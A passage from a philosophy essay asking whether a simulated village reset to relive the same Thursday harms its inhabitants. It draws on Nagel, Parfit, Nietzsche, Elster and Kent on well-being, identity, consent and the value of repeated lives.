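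If the operators erased only the villagers' memories of events, the loop might harm them in the same way. The quarrel could leave Ines a little more irritable each time, until she woke up angry with her brother without knowing why. Nobody in the village could report what was wrong. The standard reset leaves no such traces, because it restores moods, habits and reflexes along with memories. If the villagers were human sleepers connected to machines, it would have to restore their bodies too, since 1,000 days of stress and ageing would otherwise affect how they felt. The builders would need to show that nothing in any villager has changed, not only that nobody remembers.

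### Harm that nobody feels

A full reset rules out any gradual build-up of boredom or distress. Many people would go further and say that if Ines never notices the repetition, it can't harm her. The closest principle in the theory of well-being is the experience requirement. As Bramble (2016) states it in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, something can benefit or harm a being only by affecting what her experiences are like.

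The experience requirement allows for harms that the victim never notices. Bramble compares lives as wholes, so an event harms you if it makes your life worse in some respect than it would otherwise have been. Suppose that a clerk destroys a letter offering a student a scholarship. She never learns of it, but the clerk has harmed her because she would have had different and better experiences if the letter had arrived. The same is true of the captives in version C. If their ordinary days would have been worth 12 units each, then 1,000 runs at 10 units leave them 2,000 units worse off, even if every rerun counts in full. This loss meets the requirement because it is a difference in what they experience, even though they will never notice it.

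So the experience requirement rules out only complaints about facts that make no difference to anyone's experience, such as the fact that a run is the 500th or that somebody is keeping a secret from the people in it. The complaint that the villagers could have had something better can still be made.

Nagel (1970), in *Death*, argues that something can be a misfortune for a person who never discovers it. He describes a man whose friends betray him and whose acquaintances ridicule him behind his back, but who meets only politeness to his face. Nagel rejects the view that what you don't know can't hurt you, which implies that this man has suffered no misfortune. He thinks that discovering a betrayal makes us suffer because it was already bad to be betrayed.

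If the operators woke Ines after the last run and told her about the other Thursdays, she would probably be shocked. A defender of the experience requirement would have to say that the only harm was the shock, which the operators caused by telling her. Nagel would reply that if her shock was reasonable, something must already have been wrong. A hedonist can answer that we have learned to fear betrayal because disloyal friends usually do us noticeable harm later. That explains a good deal, but not the distress of a widow who learns of her husband's affair ten years after his death, when he can do her no further harm.

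Bramble, by contrast, argues that nothing can harm us without affecting our experience. If something could, he reasons, it could also harm us after we had died, and he thinks nothing can harm or benefit the dead. Van Gogh and Emily Dickinson had lonely, despairing lives, and their enormous posthumous fame did not make those lives fortunate. Bramble admits that this isn't decisive, since posthumous benefits might exist but be slight, though he can't think of a principled reason why they would always be slight. Nagel rejects the premise that the dead can't be harmed, and holds that someone who breaks a deathbed promise injures the dead man.

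Even if Nagel is right about betrayal, the loop isn't obviously a case of it, so we can leave the dead aside. Betrayal and ridicule depend on what other people do and think. A village whose operators hide the reset and laugh at the people inside would be a similar case. But if a fault in the machine causes the loop, nobody is betraying Ines.

Another of Nagel's cases is closer to repetition itself. An intelligent man suffers a brain injury that leaves him with the mind of a contented baby. His keeper meets all his needs and he doesn't mind his condition, but most people would call it a terrible misfortune for him. He is unfortunate because of who he was and what he could have become, though a baby in the same contented state would not be. Nagel concludes that most good and bad fortune belongs to a person "identified by his history and his possibilities", and not merely by his condition at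 one moment.

Ines is better off than that man, since she keeps her adult mind and uses it all day. But the loop prevents both her and her daughter from developing any further, and this is more serious for her daughter, a healthy child who will never grow up. We would find nothing wrong with the girl if we looked at only one Thursday.

Nagel also asks how real a possibility must be before missing it counts as a misfortune. Blindness is no misfortune for a mole, and a defender of the village might say that a missing Friday is just as normal for people created inside the loop. Nagel's discussion suggests two answers. One is that something can happen to everyone and still be bad, as it would be if we were all bound to die after six months of agony. The other is that a mole can't appreciate sight, whereas Ines remembers years of successive days and is counting on another. Friday is also much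 easier to provide than sight for a mole, because the operators only have to let the program run past midnight.

### Ten aims, three of them for tomorrow

Ines's plans beyond Thursday show most clearly how hedonism and desire theory differ. Suppose she has ten aims on Thursday. Seven are for the day itself, such as having breakfast with her daughter, patching the hull, swimming and making peace with her brother, and she achieves them all. The other three are to varnish the boat on Friday, launch it on Saturday and teach her daughter to sail in it. She fails to achieve these in every run, and she never finds out.

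A hedonist counts pleasure, not aims. Ines enjoys achieving the seven aims and looking forward to the other three, so her hopes for the weekend make each run better. A desire theorist counts the same hopes as losses. To measure these losses, let each fulfilled aim count as plus 1 and each frustrated aim as minus 1. The hedonist's row measures pleasure and the others measure fulfilled desires, so their totals can't be compared directly.

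| Way of counting | One run | 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism, adding up the pleasure of every run | 10 | 10,000 |
| Desire theory, with ten new desires in every run | 7 − 3 = 4 | 4,000 |
| Desire theory, with each recurring desire counted once | 7 − 3 = 4 | 4 |
| Desire theory, with daily aims counted every run and future aims once | 7 − 3 = 4 | 6,997 |
| Desire theory, with ten new desires in every run and future aims weighted triple | 7 − 9 = −2 | −2,000 |

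The row that totals 6,997 follows how we count desires in ordinary life. Somebody who wants breakfast every morning has a new desire each day, for that day's breakfast. Somebody who wants to publish a novel, and dies 30 years later without having done so, has had one desire frustrated, not 11,000, one for each day. Unlike the would-be novelist, Ines doesn't keep her desire overnight, so desire theorists would have to decide whether the one she wakes up with is new before they could say how bad the loop is.

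The row with triple weights matters more because its total is negative. If w is the weight of each future aim, one run is worth 7 − 3w, which is negative when w is greater than 7/3. Many people care more than twice as much about their children's future as about today's swim. A desire theorist could conclude that every run makes Ines's life worse, even though she goes to bed happy each time.

Williams's distinction between conditional and categorical desires gives us a way to count fewer losses. Some of our desires about tomorrow are conditional on our having a tomorrow. If you want an egg on Friday and die on Thursday night, it seems odd to count the missed egg as a further misfortune. Ines's plan to varnish the boat may be conditional in this way. Her desire to teach her daughter to sail is categorical, one of her reasons for wanting Friday to come, so the loop does frustrate it.

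The loop defeats commitments that need progress. Ines can be completely patient with her daughter within one day, but she can't bring her up, because that takes years of progress towards adulthood. Someone who sets out to count to 100 and has to start again whenever she reaches 30 is failing, even if she never realises it. Ines reconciles with her brother by supper, but if she wants a lasting peace, she needs days on which they don't quarrel.

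This reverses Williams's problem. Simple pleasures, which may fade in an endless life that moves forward, stay fresh in the loop, but the long projects that could sustain such a life get nowhere. Philosophers have replied to Williams by pointing to desires that nobody could use up, and 1000-Word Philosophy lists examples such as the desire for knowledge, for love and friendship, or to become a better person. These could keep an open-ended life interesting, but most of them need progress. A scientist in the village would make the same discovery each time Thursday repeated and never get to the next one.

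The builders could reduce the losses by choosing a better day. If they looped the Saturday on which Ines launches the boat, she would achieve more of her aims by nightfall. But they couldn't remove every aim that extends past midnight without changing what the villagers care about. Ines would be a different person if she had no hopes for her daughter's future.

### What happens to Ines at midnight

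All this assumes that the same Ines lives through all 1,000 runs. The reset can look like a death, because nobody will ever wake up with her memories of that evening. It can also look like ordinary forgetting, because if she is 40, the woman who wakes at six has the effects of about 14,600 days of life and lacks only those of the erased day.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit calls two stages of a life psychologically connected if there are direct links between them, as when someone remembers an experience, carries out an earlier intention or keeps a character trait. They are psychologically continuous if overlapping chains of such links join them. A person can therefore survive the loss of most of her memories. Bricker relies on this when he argues that someone could outlive an infinite stretch of years even though she could remember only finitely many experiences from it.

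The chain of memory and intention breaks at midnight. Ines in run 2 remembers nothing of run 1 and carries out none of the intentions she formed in it, because both runs branch from the same saved state of Thursday morning. Parfit described a similar case from his own life, in which he took sleeping pills that left him awake for an hour but erased his memory of the second half of it. During that half-hour he was continuous with his past self, but not with the man who would wake up in his bed. He thought his relation to himself the next day was therefore like a relation to another person in some respects, yet few people would call taking such a pill suicide. Ines loses about 18 waking hours each night, 36 times as much as Parfit lost.

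Parfit did not think there must be a further fact about whether the person survives, once we know how much continuity there is. So we can describe what the reset does to Ines without deciding whether it is a death. The woman who woke up on Thursday morning continues in every run, but without anything that Thursday added to her.

The woman who wakes up in run 2 has Ines's memories because the operators saved Ines's state and reloaded it. If they had saved it after Ines cut her hand, the woman would have the cut too. Somebody might object that she is still only a copy, no more Ines than a woman on a distant planet who happens to resemble Ines exactly. Schwitzgebel doubts that such a chance duplicate of you would be you, but the duplicate would exist even if Ines had never been born. The woman in run 2 depends on the saved state, which connects her to Ines on Thursday morning, though not to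 Ines on Thursday evening, since nothing that happens after the operators save the morning state affects run 2.

We can check this by asking what Ines would fear. Williams used a similar test in *The Self and the Future* (1970), where someone learns that he will be tortured tomorrow, but only after losing his memories. Williams thought that he would still be afraid for himself. Suppose we tell Ines at supper that she will have an abscessed tooth in the next run and will not remember this conversation. She would hardly be comforted to hear that the sufferer will lack her memories of one afternoon. If the toothache were a distant duplicate's, she might feel pity, but hardly dread. The test isn't conclusive, because people can fear things that will not happen to them, but it suggests that most of us would think Ines survives the reset.

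On the deprivation account of death, which Nagel defends, death is bad because of the good life it takes away, not because being dead is unpleasant. How much Ines loses at midnight therefore depends on whether she survives the reset. Suppose the operators could have given her 1,000 different days worth 10 units of pleasure each. After the first midnight, she would have had 999 of them left, worth 9,990 units. If she survives the reset and every rerun counts, she gets 999 more Thursdays, also worth 9,990 units, so she loses her progress and plans but no pleasure. If she doesn't survive it, she loses all 9,990 units, and the pleasure of the later Thursdays goes to other women who live for one day each.

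If the operators would otherwise have switched the machine off at midnight, the reset deprives her of nothing on either view. Defenders of version B, in which the villagers are natives of the simulation, may rely on this comparison, but they need to explain why the operators didn't run Friday instead. Operators who can run Thursday again can usually run Friday, which takes no more computing power and doesn't require a reset. The operators might have a good reason not to, such as knowing that a storm will destroy the village on Friday. Without one, the deprivation account counts the missing future as a loss, whether or not we call the reset a death.

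A saved copy could make that loss temporary. Nagel points out that most people would not regard suspended animation as a misfortune. A person frozen for 300 years would experience only a sudden change in her surroundings, and then her life would continue. If the operators saved Ines's state at midnight, they could later let her wake up on Friday remembering Thursday. Because the loop is exact, her midnight state is the same in every run, so one copy would hold everything any run had added to her. As long as the operators intended to use the copy, the reset would be more like a long pause in her life than the end of it.

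### Pain that returns in every run

The reset also brings back the worst parts of Ines's day. Suppose that Thursday contains 12 units of pleasure and 2 of pain, mostly from the quarrel, for a net value of 10. If every run counts in full, 1,000 runs contain 2,000 units of pain. In ordinary life, people get used to many bad things, as they do to good ones. O'Brien describes both as hedonic adaptation, in which feelings weaken as their cause recurs. People also learn to avoid what hurt them. The villagers can't adapt or learn from one run to the next, so the quarrel hurts as much in run 1,000 as it did in run 1.

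Some of this pain makes other parts of the day better. Ines would not enjoy making up with her brother if they had not quarrelled. But much ordinary pain is worth bearing only because of what happens later. A child has an injection so that she won't fall ill next year, and a student puts up with a dull afternoon to pass an exam in July. In a loop that ends at midnight, the child has 1,000 injections and never gets the benefit. Ines's sore back from mending the boat is partly wasted in the same way, unless she enjoys the work.

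The builders also need to look at each villager separately. If 99 people have a day worth 10 units and one man, Tomas, has a kidney stone that makes his day worth minus 10, one run is worth 980 units to the village, not much less than the original 1,000. After 1,000 runs the village's total is 980,000, but Tomas's is minus 10,000. In ordinary life, bad days tend to pass from one person to another. Tomas recovers, and next month somebody else falls ill. In the loop, Tomas has the bad day every time, and he can't look back on a single good one.

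A day that would be acceptable once may therefore be unacceptable as a loop. The builders would have to make the day worth living for everyone in it, including anyone who is ill or grieving. They would also have to remove any pain that hasn't led to something good for the sufferer by midnight. Ines's quarrel might pass that test, since she and her brother make up at supper, but Tomas's kidney stone would not.

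## What the inhabitants' acceptance proves

Defenders of the village can answer every worry about it by saying that the people who live there wouldn't object. This claim can mean four different things, each of which depends on what somebody would say at a different time and with different information.

- Silence: the inhabitants don't object while they know nothing about the loop.
- Acceptance once told: they wouldn't object if somebody told them about it during the day.
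- Prior consent: they agreed to the loop before they entered it.
- Informed agreement: they would agree if they knew everything relevant and reasoned well.

### Silence

Ines has never objected to the reset because she has never heard of it. Magnus (1978) points out in *Nietzsche's Existential Imperative* that memory in Nietzsche's repeating world works only within each recurrence, so nobody could learn from memory that anything had recurred. The reset itself causes the villagers' silence, so Ines would be just as silent whether the loop were the best thing that ever happened to her or a serious wrong.

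An observation is evidence for one view over another only if it is more likely when that view is true. Suppose a judge starts with even odds on whether the repetition is bad for Ines. She is certain not to complain of it either way, so her silence leaves the odds even. Now suppose the judge also starts with even odds on whether the day itself is good for her, and that she would go to bed pleased nine times in ten if it were and three times in ten if it weren't. Finding her pleased then raises the odds that the day is good to three to one. Her contentment is therefore evidence about whether Thursday is good for her, but not about whether repeating it is bad. Likewise, Tomas groans from the pain of his kidney stone, so his groans are evidence about his day but not about the loop.

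The inhabitants' contentment at bedtime is no stronger evidence after 1,000 runs than after one. Because the loop is exact, Ines ends every run in the same mood, and if she misjudges her day once, she misjudges it in the same way every time. Even if duplication is right and the reruns multiply the inhabitants' experiences, the evidence is still the testimony of the same 100 people.

### The goldfish

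We could try to get a better answer by stopping one of the inhabitants and explaining the situation. Schwitzgebel imagines doing this with a goldfish, to argue that repeating a good stretch of existence isn't pointless. He starts from the popular belief, which he notes is false, that goldfish remember only the last thirty seconds. His goldfish takes two minutes to swim around a ring-shaped pool. On every circuit it sees, does and thinks exactly the same things. It passes the same reeds and stones, and greets the same fish coming the other way as a stranger.

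Schwitzgebel thinks that if we paused the fish mid-circuit and told it that it had been this way countless times before, it would still want to see what was around the next bend. It would be right to, he thinks, because its experiences are good while it is having them. He concludes that preventing it from continuing would harm and disappoint it, and that this is equally true however many circuits it has completed.

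The argument makes it hard to believe that anyone who learned of a loop would immediately see nothing left to live for. But wanting the next moment is different from accepting the whole, so the argument doesn't show that the fish accepts its whole existence. Someone who watches a television series until three in the morning wants each new episode as it comes, but may think the next day that she wasted the night. A hiker who is glad to be walking across Spain may not want the next hour of rain. If we stop Ines while she is swimming, she will want to go on, but if we stop her during the quarrel with her brother, she may not, although the loop is the same. To accept or reject the loop, she would have to think about all of it at once. The fish can't do that for long, because it will forget our explanation within a quarter of a circuit.

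The pool also differs from the village because it has no reset at midnight. For the fish, going on is the same as going round again, but at the end of the day Ines can only go on to Friday if the day doesn't repeat. If we stop her at noon, she wants the afternoon, which she will get whether or not the day repeats. By ten to midnight she wants Friday, and the reset will prevent it. So her wish to go on counts in favour of everything in the loop except the reset, which is the part in dispute.

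The fish can only keep swimming its circuit or stop. If it keeps swimming, we learn that it prefers another circuit to stopping, but not whether it would choose a river if it could reach one. We need to ask Ines about both comparisons, because she could consistently prefer another Thursday to no more days and also prefer Friday to another Thursday.

### Telling Ines

Suppose an operator sends a messenger to Ines at noon to tell her about the loop. The messenger makes this run of the day different from the others. Jenkins, in *Time and Personal Identity in Nietzsche’s Theory of Eternal Recurrence*, describes a dispute about the same difficulty when all of history repeats. Arthur Danto argued that nobody could find evidence of the repetition, because finding it would make this cycle different from the rest. Paul Loeb replied that people could find the evidence in every cycle.

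The village's operators have the same two options. If the messenger comes only in run 500, they learn how Ines reacts, but she lives the other 999 runs in ignorance. Her reaction is good evidence of what she would have said in any of those runs, since she is the same woman at the same noon, but she never says it in them.

If the messenger comes in every run, the loop is exact again, but it is a loop of a different Thursday, in which Ines always hears the news for the first time. The messenger must use the same words in every run, so he can't tell her how many runs there have been. Nor can he say "you have lived this day before", because that would be false in run 1. He could say "this day repeats". Nietzsche's demon keeps to the same limit, since it says that its own visit will also return.

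Telling Ines could also make the day worse. If the news lowers her well-being by 6 units each time she hears it, telling her once removes 6 units in total, while telling her in all 1,000 runs removes 6,000 and reduces each day from 10 units to 4. Operators who insisted on having her acceptance in every run might get it only by making each day worse for her.

Ines may not believe the messenger, either, so if she shrugs, she may only be humouring a stranger. Loeb counts hearing the demon, or having an overwhelming sense that everything has happened before, as evidence of recurrence. Jenkins objects that people often hear voices and have déjà vu, and that such experiences would be weak evidence for a theory of the cosmos. Sinhababu and Teng (2019), in *Loving the Eternal Recurrence*, discuss Karl Löwith's claim that recurrence would shake only people who were certain it would happen. They think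 certainty is too much to ask, but they agree that someone has to engage with the idea before her response can reveal much. The messenger could help convince Ines by predicting, word for word, what neighbours who haven't heard the news will say over the next hour.

### The demon's offer

In section 341 of *The Gay Science*, Nietzsche imagines a demon telling you that your whole life will repeat, with every pain, joy and thought in the same order, down to the spider and the moonlight between the trees. He asks whether you would throw yourself down and curse the demon, or whether you have ever known a moment so tremendous that you would call him a god. He then asks how well disposed you would have to be towards yourself and your life to want this more than anything else.

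The demon's test is much harder to pass than simply not objecting, so someone who answers the demon with "I suppose that's all right" hasn't passed.

Sinhababu and Teng read the passage as a test of whether you want your life as it is. Recurrence repeats that life endlessly, each time as fresh as the first, and so magnifies whatever you already feel about it. A retired athlete could look forward to winning the championship again and again, while an opponent of an oppressive government would face its return forever. They also explain how recurrence could horrify people because of what they value most. Some Christians see life on earth as leading to heaven, and some activists live for a future without oppression. Endless recurrence puts the outcome that gives their lives a purpose out of reach.

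Ines is in a similar position on a smaller scale. She could love her Thursday and still be appalled to learn that it repeats, because she spent the morning mending a boat for Saturday. Her objection wouldn't show that the day was bad.

Magnus argues that the thought of recurrence reveals an attitude someone already has but can't produce one. He says that anyone who needs the thought to affirm her life doesn't yet affirm it. If he is right, a villager's answer is mostly evidence of her temperament. A cheerful villager and an anxious one might have equally good days and give the messenger opposite answers.

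The demon also offers Ines much more than the village does. If she lives to 80, each cycle of the demon's world contains about 29,200 of her days, including the day she launches the boat and the years in which her daughter grows up. The village gives her only one of those days, so she could welcome the demon's offer and still refuse the village's.

The news might change what Ines does. Nietzsche says the question of whether you want each thing again would lie on your actions as the greatest weight. Magnus explains that you seem free to choose because you don't remember earlier cycles, yet whatever you choose will be your choice in every cycle. If the messenger comes at noon in every run, and Ines therefore makes up with her brother an hour sooner, she spares them both 1,000 hours of quarrelling.

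### Is indifference the right answer?

The German philosopher and sociologist Georg Simmel argued in *Schopenhauer and Nietzsche* (1907) that recurrence means nothing to the person living through it. A repeated experience can matter enormously to me, he reasoned, but only because I remember the first one or because it changed me. If I am in exactly the same state the second time, I will react exactly as I did before, and the repetition can't matter to me. It matters only to a spectator who keeps all the repetitions in mind. Simmel also denied that the person who came back would be me. If infinite space contained many worlds exactly like ours, he argued, I wouldn't say that I was living in all of them.

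Ivan Soll reached a similar conclusion in 1973, writing that the prospect of endlessly repeating one's pleasures and pains should be a matter of "complete indifference". In *Nietzsche on the Eternal Recurrence*, Sinhababu reports that Kathleen Higgins and Aaron Ridley share Soll's doubt, and replies that all three overlook the total good or evil across the repetitions. If a life that is good overall repeats without end, the person living it receives as much good as heaven could offer, though spread more thinly over time, while someone whose life is bad overall receives as much evil as hell. Sinhababu argues that strong feelings about this would be appropriate, even though nothing changes within any one life.

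Sinhababu's reply assumes that the value of the repetitions adds up and that they all belong to the same person. Simmel denies the second assumption, but his reasons are weaker for the village than for the cosmos. The people in his distant worlds only resemble me, while the saved morning state also connects the woman in run 2 with Ines.

The case for indifference is also harder to accept when the day is painful. It implies that Ines would have no reason to dread an abscessed tooth in the next run, and that Tomas has no reason to hope the machine will stop tonight.

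If a villager is indifferent to the news that her day repeats forever, that gives us no reason to think the loop is good for her, whether or not Simmel and Soll are right. If they are right, she has understood the news correctly, and if they are wrong, she has overlooked something that matters to her.

### Would people live it again?

Long before Nietzsche, philosophers asked whether people would relive their lives, usually to find out whether life contains more good than bad. In section 13 of his *Theodicy* (1710), Leibniz claimed that few people at the point of death would refuse another life with the same amount of good and evil, as long as it was a different kind of life.

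Demea, a character in Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779), takes a gloomier view. He says that if you ask your acquaintances whether they would live the last ten or twenty years again, they will refuse, although they expect the next twenty to be better. He also claims that even the best scenes of life are so anxious or tedious that we fix our hopes and fears on the future. Benjamin Franklin, by contrast, wrote in the autobiography he began in 1771 that he would agree to live his life again from the beginning. He would have liked to correct some of its faults, as authors do in a second edition, but he would have accepted it unchanged.

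Leibniz and Demea disagree less than they seem to, because they have different alternatives in mind. Leibniz's dying person knows nothing of a life to come, so the choice is between more life and none. Demea's acquaintances compare reliving old years with living new ones. A woman whose thirties were good might still refuse to relive them because she is looking forward to her fifties. The people in O'Brien's study who preferred a new city to a repeat made the same kind of comparison.

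If the operators could run Friday, Demea's comparison applies, and it counts against the loop. If their only alternative is to switch the machine off, Leibniz's comparison is more relevant, but he made acceptance depend on variety, which an exact loop can't provide. It's not obvious why variety should matter to someone who would remember nothing of her previous life. Perhaps Leibniz was describing what appeals to people when they choose, which may differ from what they would miss afterwards.

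The Satisfaction With Life Scale, which Ed Diener and three colleagues published in 1985, includes a related item. People rate from 1 to 7 how much they agree with the statement "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing." This measures how content they are with what has happened, but a person can be very content with her life without wanting to live it twice. Someone who disagrees with the statement might be eager to live her life again because she would do things differently.

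A more useful survey would explain to respondents that people in the repeating day would remember nothing and could change nothing. It would then ask respondents to choose between repeating a particular day and having no further days, and separately between repeating that day and having an equally good new one. Even so, the respondents would be outsiders imagining a repetition, and like O'Brien's forecasters they might underrate it.

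### Agreeing before the first morning

The volunteers in version A seem to have accepted the loop more fully than anyone else, since they chose it. They could also have known exactly what they were choosing, unlike people who marry or emigrate, because once the builders have fixed the day, a volunteer can watch every minute of it in advance, including the quarrel.

But the woman who wakes up at six doesn't remember agreeing and can't ask to leave. We sometimes let people bind themselves in advance. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens, and told them to ignore him if he begged for release. A patient can agree to an unpleasant procedure under a drug that leaves her awake but prevents her from remembering it. In both cases, the person who agreed goes on afterward with the life in which the decision made sense. The volunteer has given up that life, and she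 will never be able to say whether her decision was worth it.

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society should not enforce a contract by which someone sells himself into slavery. His reason was that we respect people's choices for the sake of their freedom, and this choice gives up all future use of it. The volunteer gives up less than a slave does, because nobody orders her about and she still decides whether to apologise to her brother, but she can never again decide whether to continue the loop. A defender of the loop might compare her to a patient who refuses life-saving treatment, which also gives up every later choice and which most of us think the patient may do. However, the patient does not have to live with that refusal afterwards. In the village, somebody lives with the volunteer's decision every day, and it prevents that person from carrying out plans for the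 weekend.

A similar dispute concerns people with dementia. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin argued that we should follow the instructions a person gave while she was competent, even if she now seems happy in a condition she had said she would not want to live in. He reasoned that her earlier wishes express her view of her life as a whole, and that she can no longer form such a view. Rebecca Dresser replied that doctors should attend to the interests of the patient in front of them.

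Even Dworkin's position gives the volunteer limited support. He grants the earlier self authority because the later one has lost the ability to judge her own life. But Ines is a competent adult who lacks a fact that the operators could tell her in a minute.

Hiding the choice from the volunteers creates another problem. For a volunteer who is a teacher from Glasgow with two grown-up sons to wake up in the village suspecting nothing, the builders must remove her memories of volunteering, Glasgow, her work and her sons. The more they remove, the less clear it is that the woman who wakes up is the woman who agreed, and if she isn't, one person has consented on behalf of another.

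The best case would be a volunteer who had really lived in the village and chose to return to a day from her own past. Restoring that morning would erase her memory of the choice without giving her any false memories. Even then, if she chose at 50 to return to a day when she was 40, she would be deciding for a younger self who still had plans for the next ten years.

Ines's daughter can't have volunteered as a child, because version A admits only adults. Either an adult gave up her grown-up mind to become the girl at breakfast, or the girl has no mind, or she is a real child who was put there without being asked.

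### What a well-informed villager would choose

Nobody in the village ever gives informed agreement, so we have to work out what they would say. A natural method is to imagine Ines with all the relevant knowledge and ask what she would choose. But if that meant remembering all 999 earlier Thursdays, she would probably be sick of them, and the actual Ines isn't. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel raised a general difficulty of this kind: living one life can change how someone responds to the next, so there may be no one who can compare them all fairly.

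Peter Railton suggested in 1986 that we ask what a fully informed person would want for her actual, less informed self. We would then ask the informed Ines what she wants for the woman who is about to wake up at six knowing nothing. She could disregard her own boredom, since the other woman won't share it, but she could still consider her daughter's future. She would probably choose another Thursday over nothing, and Friday over another Thursday, so her agreement would depend on what else the operators could provide.

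Even well-informed inhabitants' acceptance might be suspect if it were an adaptive preference, meaning one shaped by a lack of better options. Jon Elster's example in *Sour Grapes* (1983) is the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster says this happens without the fox noticing, unlike a deliberate effort to want less. It also differs from a change of preference that comes from learning what grapes taste like, because an adaptive preference tends to reverse if the grapes come within reach.

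Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to poverty in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She describes women in a dry region of Andhra Pradesh who were malnourished and had no reliable clean water, but who apparently felt no anger about it until they learned from a government programme that things could be different. She therefore judges people's situations by what they can do and be, and gives their satisfaction much less weight.

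Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), warns that outsiders are too quick to assume that deprived people can't choose for themselves. She considers a preference suspect if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, arose in conditions that were bad for her flourishing, and would probably change if she reflected on it in better conditions. She wants outsiders to talk to the people concerned to find out whether a preference is suspect.

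Ines's everyday contentment isn't adaptive in Elster's sense. His example is the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, but Ines hasn't lowered her hopes to fit the loop. She still wants to launch the boat on Saturday, and she falsely believes that she will.

She might develop an adaptive preference after the messenger's visit. By evening, she might say that Friday would not have been worth much and that one good Thursday is enough. The operators could test this by offering to run Friday. If she accepted at once, she had probably lost interest in Friday only because she thought she couldn't have it. If she still chose Thursday, we would have more reason to take her preference seriously.

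On Nussbaum's approach, how Ines came to be content matters less than what the loop prevents her from doing, such as raising her child. Khader's account raises the most doubt about the daughter's acceptance. A girl happy never to grow up would have a preference that conflicts with basic flourishing, and she would very likely give it up if she had the chance to become a woman.

The builders of version B could avoid these conflicts by creating natives who didn't want a Friday. Elster's account doesn't quite cover such people, because the fox adjusts his own preferences, whereas the builders would have chosen the natives' preferences. The natives would be perfectly content with the loop, but their contentment would be evidence of the builders' skill, much like the villagers' silence.

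The captives in version C have a different reason to distrust their first reaction. They don't know they had other lives, so a messenger who told them only about the reset would leave out the most important fact. If their former lives were better than the village, they would probably want to go back. If they had been starving, they might not, though they could still be angry that nobody had asked them.

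The table gives the most likely answers for each version, assuming that the villagers care about their futures as Ines does.

| | A: volunteers | B: natives | C: captives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Evidence about the day only | Evidence about the day only | Evidence about the day only |
| Acceptance once told | Uncertain, even if they learn that they chose the loop | Yes if the alternative is nothing, no if it is Friday | No, once they learn about their former lives, unless those were worse |
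| Prior consent | Yes, but from someone whose memories they lack | Impossible, as they did not exist | None, though the operators could have asked |
| Informed agreement | Plausible if their reasons for entering still apply to them | Depends on whether the operators could run Friday | Unlikely, unless their former lives were worse |

The natives and the captives could actually agree to the loop only from inside it, after somebody had told them about it. Their agreement would count as consent only if the operators would honor a refusal, for example by letting Ines go on to Friday if she refused another Thursday. If they would reset her at midnight whatever she said, they would only be finding out how she feels about it.

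## How much good each further repetition adds

Whether Ines has reason to accept another Thursday depends partly on how much good it would do her. Suppose the operators could either run her day another 999 times or switch the machine off. If duplication is right, she would feel the later runs just as she feels the first. But even someone who agrees that the experience happens again can doubt that the repeat is worth as much as the original.

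### Four valuations

Schwitzgebel compares three universes. The first runs from its Big Bang to its collapse and then ends, the second goes through exactly the same history twice, and the third repeats it forever. If one history is worth x, two could be worth 2x (linear value), between x and 2x (diminishing returns), x (equal value) or less than x (loss of value). He is asking how good the universe is, whereas we mostly want to know how good the loop is for Ines, but the same four answers are possible.

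Calculating totals requires a rule for how much each run adds. Diminishing returns could follow many rules, and the table uses two. Under the geometric rule, each run adds 90% as much as the previous one, so the series begins 10, 9, 8.1. Under the harmonic rule, run k adds 10/k, so the series begins 10, 5, 3.3. In the loss-of-value case, each rerun takes one unit off the total. The last column shows how good 1,000 different days would have to be, on average, to equal the loop.

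| Valuation | What run k adds | Total after 1,000 runs | Matching value of a different day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear value | 10 | 10,000 | 10 |
| Equal value | 10 for run 1, then 0 | 10 | 0.01 |
| Diminishing returns, geometric | 10 × 0.9^(k−1) | just under 100 | 0.1 |
| Diminishing returns, harmonic | 10/k | about 75 | 0.075 |
| Loss of value | 10 for run 1, then −1 | −989 | −0.989 |

The geometric total after N runs is 100 × (1 − 0.9^N), which never reaches 100. It passes 90 after 22 runs, so the other 978 of 1,000 runs add less than 10 units. The harmonic total is lower after 1,000 runs but has no upper limit. Each time the number of runs doubles, the total grows by about 7 units, and it passes 100 at run 12,367.

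Suppose the operators could instead give Ines 1,000 different days, each worth 5 units, or half as much as her Thursday. Since none would repeat another, all would count in full, for a total of 5,000 units. Of the rules in the table, only linear value makes the loop worth more than these days. On the harmonic rule, the loop would need about 10^217 runs to reach the same total.

That result seems less plausible if the different days are worse. A thousand different days of hunger, at 2 units each, are worth 2,000 units, more than the loop on every rule except the linear one. On equal value, even a thousand different days worth 0.02 units each, barely better than nothing, would be twice as good for Ines as the whole series of happy Thursdays.

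One way to avoid this is to keep diminishing returns but stop the decline at some point. If the first run is worth 10 and each later one 6, the loop totals 6,004 and beats the dull days. Schwitzgebel's view is closest to this. Partly because of his goldfish example, he rejects equal value and loss of value, though he allows that later repetitions may make the first one less valuable. He also holds that endless repetition is infinitely valuable if the amount each repetition adds doesn't shrink towards zero. Under the harmonic rule, the total is infinite even though the additions do shrink towards zero, because they shrink slowly enough.

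### Replication futility

In *Replication Ethics*, the physicist Kent (2017) named two doubts about linear value. Kent imagines several 21-year-olds dying of a disease that has spared their brains. We have just enough time to scan their brains, and can then continue their lives as software in rich simulated surroundings. Nothing in the simulations affects anyone outside. We can run the life of one patient, Alice, N times, or run the lives of N different patients once each. All the lives would be equally good.

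If each life has value V, running Alice's life N times and running N different lives both produce NV. Running Alice's life N times would probably be cheaper, since it takes only one scan, so someone who believes value is linear should choose it. Kent uses "replication inferiority" for the view that N runs of Alice's life are less valuable than N different lives. "Replication futility" is the stronger claim that N runs of her life are only as valuable as one. Kent points out that someone can accept futility while granting that every copy of Alice has her own experiences. Futility therefore doesn't depend on unification, although unification would be one reason to believe it.

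It's harder to explain why a copy should be worth less. We are less grateful for an eleventh orange than for the first because we get tired of oranges. But Kent notes that nobody gets tired of Alices, since nobody outside meets them, and Alice, like Ines, can't get tired of repeating her life. He still finds it hard to believe that a billion identical Alices would be as good as a billion different people. He also says he would be happy to be promised an extra year of life as an emulation, but would feel little extra gratitude if told the year would be copied exactly.

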